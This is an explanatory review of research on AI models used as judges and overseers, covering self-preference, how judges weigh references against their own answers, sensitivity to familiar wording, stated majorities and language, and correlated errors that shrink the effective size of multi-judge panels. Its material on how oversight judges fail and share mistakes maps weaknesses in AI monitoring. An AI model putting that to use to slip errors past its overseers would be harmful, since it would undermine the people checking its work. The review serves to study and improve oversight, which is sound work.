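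That may be right, but the rise in false acceptance could have a simpler cause. When a model checks its own work, a better judge is also a better solver, and Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers' errors are harder to detect. The same applies, to a lesser degree, when a judge grades other models in its family, because strong judges tend to come from families with other strong models. This affects the comparison across families less, because every judge in it grades a broadly similar mix of solvers.

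Some models also check their work without being asked. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that remain after this have already passed one check by the same model, so it isn't surprising that a second check adds little.

In another test, the team converted written solutions from 12 models into numerical vectors and measured how close each solver's vectors were to each judge's. The closer they were, the more often the judge accepted the solver's wrong answers, even when the two models came from different families. A shared answer key would produce this result, but so would a shared style, because the vectors reflect the whole text of a solution. Comparing only the final answers, on questions both models got wrong, would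 distinguish between the two explanations.

Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for commonsense questions and specialized science. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking at its rows, columns and boxes, without having solved it, but checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as supplying it. A judge therefore depends more on its own answer in a rare domain made up mostly of isolated facts than in a rare branch of mathematics. Choosing a judge from another model family should help, although different families share some mistakes.

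### When the reference contradicts the judge

The obvious remedy is to give the judge a trusted reference answer, though this is expensive in domains with few experts. It works only if the judge follows the reference even when its own answer differs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges did this on four sets of factual questions.

For each question, the researchers created a second reference answer by replacing the original with a false one, then wrote a candidate response to match each reference. For the question of who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 World Cup, the original answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces him with someone from elsewhere in the question set, such as Joyce John II. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

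Each judge grades both responses against both references, and its instructions are to mark a response correct if it matches the reference. Write $\text{ACC}^o$ for its accuracy with the original reference and $\text{ACC}^s$ for its accuracy with the swapped one, each averaged over the two responses. The measure of interest is

$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}^o - \text{ACC}^s.$$

A judge that relied only on the reference would have a gap of zero. A judge that relied only on its own answer, and whose answer was always correct, would score 100% with the original reference and 0% with the swapped one.

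On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a loss of 48.7 points, while GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, a loss of 2.3. Size alone didn't help. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the loss on these questions grew from 42.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 57.6 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Training a model to reason at length seemed to help, since Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points in its ordinary version and 13.8 in its reasoning version.

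The judge's accuracy differs quite a bit from this average depending on which response it was grading. The next table shows accuracy on the same science questions for each response, always with a false, randomly chosen reference.

| Judge | Accepts the false response that matches the reference (%) | Rejects the true response that contradicts it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the reference | 100 | 100 |
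| Follows only its own correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o rejected most responses. It seems to have required a response to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which no response could do. The small Qwen3 model usually accepted a response that agreed with either. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-72B come closest to grading by their own answers, though neither does so consistently. We therefore can't determine from a single gap figure how much a judge is grading by its own answer.

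Lee and colleagues also compared swaps that used famous names with swaps that used obscure ones, taking the 50 most viewed and 50 least viewed people in one of the question sets. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. This is the opposite of a bias toward popular answers, which would have made the judges accept Elizabeth II as the best goalkeeper more readily than an obscure person. They resisted her more, presumably because they know enough about her to be sure she wasn't a goalkeeper. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models have less chance to learn firmly.

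Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict reduced the gap with plausible swaps on all four question sets, for example from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA, the set of questions about entities of varying popularity. With random swaps, it widened the gap on three of the four sets, most on the science questions, from 48.7 to 66.2 points. PopQA was again the exception, and the gap there fell from 27.1 to 15.7 points. The team read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overruled the reference. In one, the false reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the enemy is Shere Khan and marked the response wrong, although it matched the reference.

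GPT-4o broke its instructions there, but it was right about the book. In most of these tests, the original reference is true and the swapped one is false, so a judge that resists the swap favors the correct answer. That can be useful, because a judge that always followed its reference would have accepted every error in MT-Bench's answer key. Telling GPT-4o to ignore its own knowledge narrowed the gap on the science questions to 34.1 points, but it would also make GPT-4o less likely to detect a bad reference.

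In a rare domain, the danger is instead that the reference is true and the judge is wrong. One condition tested by Lee and colleagues comes close to this. They first asked each judge the questions and kept those where its answer disagreed with the original reference. They then used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. If judges graded mainly by their own answers, they would do badly with the original reference and well with the swapped one, and the gap would be near −100 points. The paper shows results for one set, real search questions from Google users, and the gap there was close to zero.

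So when judges had a reference, their own differing answers had little effect on their grading. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that human references restored most of GPT-4o's agreement on questions it couldn't answer. This may be because a judge that gets a question wrong is often unsure of its answer and accepts a better one when it sees it.

The result is weaker than it could be because the paper reports only the gap in this condition, not the two accuracies behind it. A judge that scored 95% with both references would have a gap of zero, and so would one that scored 50% with both. The second case could plausibly happen because some of the differing answers are very close in meaning. In the paper's example, the question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference is "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". A judge that considered both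 acceptable would mark both responses correct every time and score 50% with either reference.

The condition also mixes confident answers with guesses. A judge might be confident in a popular misconception, and the other results suggest that judges give up confident answers less easily. Splitting these cases by how sure the judge was of its wrong answer, and by how many other models gave the same one, would show whether judges still follow a correct reference when it contradicts a popular mistake.

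## Familiar wording and stated majorities

A judge might also prefer an answer because its wording is familiar or because the prompt says most people agree with it. Either can happen even if the judge has no answer of its own.

### Perplexity and specialist answers

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, perplexity is

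$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives each actual next token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each one a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

The proverb "Lightning never strikes twice in the same place" is false, but replacing "never" with "often" makes it true. If each word is one token and a model gives every word of the proverb a probability of 1/2, the proverb has a perplexity of 2. If the model gives "often" a probability of only 1/500 and the other words keep theirs, that one unexpected word doubles the perplexity to about 4.

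Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges score low-perplexity text higher, whoever wrote it. They suggest that high-perplexity text may come from domains the judge doesn't fully understand. A correct specialist answer could score lower than a common misconception because it often contains terms or names that are rare in training text, while the misconception appears there many times, often in the same words.

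There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect than the lightning example suggests. First, a single word has little effect on the perplexity of a long response. In a response of 400 tokens, the same substitution would raise perplexity by only about 1.4%, so the total mostly reflects the response's style. Second, jargon can be predictable. A model trained on many medical papers may assign a higher probability to a clinical phrase than to a layperson's paraphrase of it.

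### Do judges favor familiar text?

Wataoka and colleagues wanted to explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared responses from two chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response.

The team then grouped pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity to the judge. Most of the six open models tested tended to prefer the response with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. Self-preference could therefore be a special case of a preference for familiar text, because a model's own writing is usually predictable to it.

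This analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because the team couldn't obtain its perplexity values. The six models it covers are weak by current standards, although the team found a similar pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3. Also, the benchmark was human preference, and people don't always prefer the correct answer.

A newer study, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), looked for the same pattern in judges grading other models from their own family. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared responses from all four, never including their own. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7% of the wins, counting ties as half, while the other three judges gave them only 42.1%. The Yi judge's near-even split therefore favored Yi, a fairly weak model, by 7.6 points relative to the other judges. Across all four families,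 sharing a family with the judge added 6.7 points to a model's share of wins.

Responses from the judge's own family were also more familiar to it. Their average log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4, as in the lightning example. Awuni and colleagues added the judge's familiarity with each response to a regression that already included measures of quality, style and length. The same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, so the increase in the odds of winning for a response from the judge's own family fell from about 35% to about 12%.

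### Familiarity and real quality

Awuni and colleagues point out that familiarity does not necessarily cause that 61% of the preference. Clarity and good organization may make a response both easier to predict and better. Familiarity and quality probably overlap in factual answers too, since most popular answers are correct.

Awuni and colleagues added blind human verdicts to the regression to control for differences in quality. The same-family coefficient barely changed, going from 0.370 to 0.382 on the 248 comparisons with usable labels, so quality as the human graders saw it doesn't explain the family preference. But this check didn't include familiarity, and it can't show how much of the link between familiarity and winning comes from quality. The two graders also agreed on only 66.5% of the comparisons they labeled.

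The judges were also unreliable, as swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The study counted those pairs as ties, which would hide any family preference in them. It also left out mathematics and code, where one could check whether the familiar response was the wrong one.

### Self-preference without familiar wording

Other studies suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation for self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether outputs met specific yes-or-no criteria. For programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed, so the right verdict was known. Their measure is

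$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false acceptance rate on the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' outputs}},$$

where 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of GPT-5's ratio comes from the difficulty of spotting a strong model's mistakes. Among outputs of similar difficulty, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and it was zero in the easiest.

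The team could measure perplexity for nine open-weight judges. In the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge, the overall ratio was still 1.48 on code but only 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

The result on code is evidence against familiarity as the sole cause, but a quarter of all outputs is a wide group, and a judge's own code may still be the most familiar within it. The HealthBench result is very weak evidence either way, because these nine judges' ratios averaged about 1.0 there before any control for perplexity, leaving almost no self-preference to explain. The hidden answer key may explain the code result better, since a judge that misunderstood a problem when writing the program may misunderstand it again when checking, regardless of wording.

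Whether a judge recognizes its own output could also matter. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. But a judge may recognize its work because it reads as familiar.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Each model's selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

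Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference shrank to +0.003 points after the team adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The team then labeled selections as the judge's own or another model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, whether or not it was true. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

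Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity hypothesis, since a judge should find its own selections most familiar. That inference is weak because the hypothesis concerns perplexity, which they didn't measure, and their design removed most of the variation in wording that would make perplexity differ. The experiment does show that a label alone can create self-preference.

AI judges may also share a preference for model-written text. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, papers and films. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, compared with 36% for human judges. Models favored their own descriptions by only 1.9 points beyond this shared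 preference, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The familiarity hypothesis would predict the shared preference if model-written text is familiar to all models, but the experiment didn't measure perplexity. The results suggest that switching to a judge from another company won't remove this preference, which is a separate problem from mistakes that model families share.

### The same answer in two languages

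Translation changes the wording of an answer while keeping its meaning, so it comes close to a direct test. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, took exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. A judge saw one right and one wrong answer, for example a correct answer in Chinese and a wrong one in English, and the prompt told it to disregard the language. The team also reversed the languages and measured

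$$\text{English preference} = \text{Acc}_{\text{English right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{other right}},$$

where each term is the judge's accuracy when the right answer is in that language. This has the same form as the popularity tilt, with English in the role of the popular answer. The questions and options are the same in both conditions, so difficulty largely cancels out.

When the question was in English, most of the seven judges, which included GPT-5.1, preferred English answers for most languages. When the question was in the non-English language, the judges varied. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always preferred English, but M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained specifically for multilingual judging, almost always preferred the other language, which a simple preference for English wouldn't explain.

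Perplexity explained only part of the preference. When M-Prometheus-14B compared English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at around −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge also favored an English answer more strongly when the competing answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to a regression on perplexity improved the fit only a little for Chinese, and most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

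The Yoruba result may reflect poor comprehension more than preference. Two of the judges performed close to chance in Yoruba and Swahili even in some tests where both answers were in the same language. A judge that can't understand an answer can't check it, and may choose the one it does understand. The same could happen with a specialist answer in English.

These figures may also understate the importance of perplexity. The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style, then calculated perplexity only for the words that stated the answer. They acknowledge that noise from this step would make perplexity look less important and language more important.

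### When the weaker model is right

An older study, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), raised the possibility that judges reward the polish of strong models even when those models are wrong. In the study, open models judged pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. When exactly one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy was high, sometimes close to 100%, if the stronger model had written the correct one, but often below 20% if the weaker model had. The team could also predict 70–75% of verdicts from stylistic features such as sequences of parts of speech.

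The 20% score is weaker evidence against the judges than it appears. Judges could also answer that both solutions were correct or that neither was, so random guessing would score 25%, and a wrong verdict didn't always mean choosing the stronger model's mistake. The cases are also unusual, because each is a problem that a weak model solved and a strong one missed. Such problems may contain traps that catch strong judges too, and any errors in the answer key would tend to be concentrated among them. The success of the style-based predictions is also ambiguous, because style reveals which model wrote a solution and the stronger model is usually right.

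Newer judges still have trouble with strong models' mistakes. In the coding experiment by Pombal and colleagues, 65% of the tests that GPT-5's programs failed were in outputs that the 12 judges graded with less than 70% accuracy on average. The figure was 19% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. But the judges graded one program at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether they would choose a strong model's wrong answer over a weak model's right one.

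### Telling the judge what most people think

In the bandwagon test, the prompt includes a claim that most people prefer one of the two responses. Lukassen and colleagues ran four versions of the test on 439 questions in October 2026, with claimed majorities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The claimed majority always preferred the worse response.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they receive the same prompt again, so the team subtracted those changes. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, changed 15% of its verdicts when the sentence was present and 9% when the prompt was repeated unchanged, which leaves 6 changes per 100 verdicts beyond chance. The table includes two typed decision models, the cheaper judges that return probabilities, both built on Qwen3.8-27B.

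| Judge | Type | Changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model, 2026 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model, 2026 | 5 | 4 to 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 6 | 4 to 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Language model, 2026 | 6 | 3 to 9 |
| GPT-4o | Language model, 2024 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
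| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older language model | 15 | 11 to 18 |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed decision model | 26 | 22 to 30 |
| Clef | Typed decision model | 27 | 23 to 31 |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole interval is above 5, so none of the 2026 language models counted as biased. Even so, the sentence led four of the five to change significantly more verdicts than chance would explain, and their share of verdicts for the favored response rose by 5 to 9 points. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claim, saying "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy".

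The eight typed decision models ranged from 3 to 27. The two built on Qwen3.8-27B were more than four times as susceptible as Qwen3.8-27B itself. This could come from the additional training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation, but the study did not separate these causes.

Added cues changed uncertain verdicts much more often than confident ones. Across most of the study's tests, they flipped 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. Judges are probably uncertain more often in rare domains, so a stated majority may influence them more there than on the study's mix of coding, role-play and general questions.

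A judge that can't decide might reasonably give some weight to a stated majority, since a real majority is often evidence. The test counts this as a mistake because the invented majority always supports the worse response. "Worse" here means that the source dataset marked the response as rejected, and some rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones.

The reputation of the supposed author had even less effect. When the prompt attributed the worse response to a strong current model and the better one to an old, weak model, four of the five 2026 language models changed 1 or 2 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, and Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 6. The prestige of human authors may affect peer review differently.

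### Changing only how specialized the wording is

Wording alone can strongly affect current judges. In another test by Lukassen and colleagues, judges compared two explanations that both reached the right answer to a mathematics or science question, one clearer than the other. The typical 2026 language model chose the clearer explanation 97% of the time. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote that explanation in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the figure fell to 30%. The rewrites may have made the explanations less clear, so tone may not be the only reason for the drop.

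None of these experiments holds correctness fixed and varies only how specialized the wording is. Awuni and colleagues call for a similar test, one that changes how predictable a response is without changing its quality. For rare domains, an experimenter could take a correct answer and a popular wrong one and write each in both everyday and specialist language. Judges would then grade the four versions separately. If $a$ is the share of answers they accept, the effect of wording is

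$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[(a_{\text{right, everyday}} - a_{\text{right, specialist}}) + (a_{\text{wrong, everyday}} - a_{\text{wrong, specialist}})\Big].$$

A positive value would mean that everyday wording helps an answer whether or not the answer is true. Measuring each version's perplexity would show whether familiarity could explain this, since specialist wording can also be familiar to a model.

Writing the everyday versions is the difficult part, because familiar wording can be less accurate. "Aspirin thins the blood" is the familiar way of saying that aspirin keeps platelets from clumping together, but a judge would have good reason to mark it down as less accurate. Experts in each field would have to confirm that the two versions in each pair make the same claim.

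## Why several overseers share the same mistake

Developers often guard against one judge's mistakes by polling several judges. Suppose three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers. If they err independently, all three accept the same wrong answer 2.7% of the time ($0.3^3$), so a unanimous verdict is strong evidence. If they make identical mistakes, all three accept it 30% of the time, and the second and third judges make developers more confident in the verdict without making it more reliable.

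Judges might share mistakes because they lean toward the same popular answers, but also because some questions are hard for every model, because the judges all read a vague instruction the same way, or because the answer key is wrong. A high rate of shared mistakes therefore doesn't prove that judges favor popular answers.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. For 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

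The chance figures assume that models are equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. When models favor one wrong option, their agreement rate rises, so this measure partly counts wrong answers that are popular among models. It doesn't show whether people make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

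$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that the two models pick the same option, if each picks according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, for questions with $m$ options, is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement.

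Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their choice. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, and on 6 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues' measure is then 6/10, or 60%. The other measure, $\kappa_p$, is about 0.31, since $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.76$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 0.653$. A simpler statistic, the correlation between the models' errors, ignores which wrong option they chose. Independent models would both be wrong on 4 questions on average instead of 10, so the correlation is $(0.10 - 0.04)/(0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.375$.

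Both teams found that more capable models share more mistakes. On Helm, when either model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, their agreement on errors was about 5 points higher. Agreement was only about 2 points higher when the two models had the same developer.

Goel and colleagues also had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 10 points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges would produce this result if they graded by comparing each answer with their own.

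### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The error correlation determines how much extra information more judges provide. If each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the average error of $n$ judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)r\big].$$

Independent judges would reach the same variance with a smaller panel, of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

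*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of ten was equivalent to. The panel used five small open models with two prompts each. The ten judged which response was better in each of 1,133 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation $r$ of 0.21. They were therefore equivalent to $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above $1/r$, or about 4.8.

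The team also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. The table compares panels on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Effective size | Majority accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

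Hossain and colleagues warn that effective size doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The three frontier judges had the smallest effective size and the highest majority accuracy, though they beat the mixed panel by only 7 pairs. Their small effective size means that their agreement provides little evidence beyond one judge's opinion. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

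Errors in the answer key could produce much of this correlation. Suppose 4% of the pairs carry the wrong label, every judge is marked wrong on those, and each judge independently gets another 4% wrong. The judges then score 92%, and their errors correlate at 0.48, even though their real mistakes are independent. If each judge instead gets another 30% wrong, the same bad labels produce a correlation of only 0.08. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this for the weak ten-judge panel, where one would expect little effect.

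Bad labels may explain part of why Kim and colleagues found that stronger models share more of their errors, because bad labels make up a growing share of a model's errors as its real errors become rarer. Questions where even strong models choose a popular wrong answer would have the same effect. To separate these explanations, experts would need to recheck the questions that several strong models get wrong.

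*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a better answer key, though it was based on opinion. Nine AI judges from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong label. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent votes.

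Hard items explained only 6.8% of that shortfall, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and models may find different items hard. The annotators' votes were much closer to independent, with an effective size of 5.8. This comparison favors the annotators, because a mistake that most of them share counts as the right answer.

Few people make these shared mistakes, so they are not widely believed errors. Many came from the models' tendency to answer "contradiction" too often. On items that all nine judges missed, wrong "contradiction" answers made up 51% of the errors, although "contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of the items.

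### Shared verdicts in science and medicine

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested whether judges accept the same false claims. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and changed a number or swapped a name for a plausible alternative. Three small judges from different families then marked each claim as true or false without a reference. The main analysis kept only false claims that GPT-4o could detect, to exclude claims that were too hard to detect. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the claims with a changed number, about 3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They all accepted 3.1% of the claims with a swapped name, 18 times the expected rate.

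The pattern also held for scientific claims, which are closer to a rare domain. The three small judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false scientific claims, and a majority accepted 21%. A panel of larger models did no better, unanimously accepting 21 claims and accepting 23% by majority. When the small judges could read the abstract of the relevant paper, they didn't unanimously accept any false claim.

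The shared mistakes here look more like ignorance than a preference for popular answers. Zhou and Lin chose the false details to be plausible, not famous, and the majority of the small panel also rejected about 40% of the true scientific claims. All three judges seem to have relied on whether a claim sounds right. Ignorant judges can make correlated mistakes if they use the same cues, so voting doesn't necessarily cancel those mistakes out.

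*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures how often other judges repeat one judge's mistakes in medicine. Jev, a typed decision model, checked chatbot replies from HealthBench against criteria such as whether a reply gives the right advice. It made 92 errors, with physicians' verdicts as the answer key. Three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 55.8% of their verdicts on those cases.

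Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the expected figure, 27.5%, from each judge's rate of making the same mistake on other replies with the same criterion and label, so the comparison allows for judges that are generally lenient or strict on a criterion. The overlap was larger on the 12 errors in which Jev was most confident. The other judges repeated its answer in 32 of 36 verdicts on these, when 10 would be expected if the judges erred independently. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the overlap.

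Overseers might share a mistake because they read the instructions the same way. In one of the study's other datasets, all three human raters said that a chat reply used the fact it had been given, although the prompt stated that there was no fact. Every AI judge said that the reply didn't use one. Their disagreement with the raters counts as a shared mistake, but the judges seem to have been right. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that human raters often follow conventions missing from the written criteria, but they couldn't separate this explanation from shared training or a reluctance to give top marks.

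Developers can also create agreement by how they select judges. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers Thai bar-exam essays on which three examiners disagreed about a point the regulations leave open. One examiner gave one of the answers a 1, the other two gave it 7 and 8, and three AI judges gave it 5.5 to 6. None of the AI judges adopted the minority reading. A judge that did would agree less with the examiners' average, so a developer who selects judges by that agreement would drop it even if the minority reading were correct.

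### Unanimous wrong answers to medical questions

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a model's answers instead of its grades. The researchers sampled eight answers to each multiple-choice question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On the expert-level set MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

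Eight samples from one model are much less independent than samples from eight different models, so these figures mostly measure how consistently one model repeats its mistakes. They also don't isolate the effect of rarity. A MedXpertQA question can be hard because it concerns a rare disease, because it takes several steps of reasoning, or because its wrong options are well written. The team didn't check whether other models or doctors would choose the same wrong answers.

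To find out which unanimous answers would withstand a challenge, the team tried to argue the model out of them:

1. The model wrote search queries for evidence that contradicted its answer or supported another option.
2. The system retrieved medical documents with those queries.
3. The model answered the question eight more times with the documents in its prompt, along with an instruction to consider the opposing case.

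An answer "flipped" if it lost its majority. Across three benchmarks, 14.0–26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3–5.5% of right ones. The retrieved evidence seems to have caused the flips. On MedQA, the instruction alone flipped none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents flipped only 1.0% of the wrong ones. With the real documents and a neutral instruction, 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones flipped.

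But right answers are far more common than wrong ones, so a flip is a weaker sign of error than those percentages suggest. On MedQA, with 100 wrong and 646 right answers, the two ranges correspond to 14–27 wrong answers and 21–36 right answers flipping. A flip also doesn't mean the model moved to the right answer.

At least 73% of the wrong unanimous answers remained after the model searched for evidence. These answers may have been too firmly fixed in the model for evidence to change them, or the model's own search queries may not have found good counter-evidence. The second explanation seems especially likely in a rare domain, where there are fewer documents to find.

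A measure of how well the eight explanations supported one another barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On MedQA, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The team had expected the explanations for a shared mistake to be inconsistent, since no real mechanism supports it.

### When mistakes scatter

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results from panels. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved a problem without seeing the others' work, and the most common final answer became the panel's answer. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, all four agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those.

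In another test, the panel chose among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written to each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It picked a correct solution for 56.7% of the problems, the highest score possible with those solutions. Taking the most common answer gave 36.7%, and having a model score its own solutions gave 30.0%.

Liu attributes this success to models making different mistakes. But the errors of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.47, which is higher than in Kohli's panel. The correlation was 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.68 for repeated samples of one model. The models often failed on the same problems but gave different wrong answers.

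Liu's formula for the shared-error floor, the rate at which all $M$ models give the same wrong answer, keeps these two things apart:

$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy and $r$ is their error correlation. The product is the chance that all the models are wrong. The number $s$ is the chance that a wrong model gives one particular tempting answer, so $s^M$ is the chance that they all do.

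Take four models with 60% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5, which makes $k = 1$. All four are wrong on

$$0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 \approx 19\%$$

of problems, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. If half of each model's errors fall on the tempting answer, all four agree on it only 1.2% of the time. If 90% do, they agree on it 12.5% of the time.

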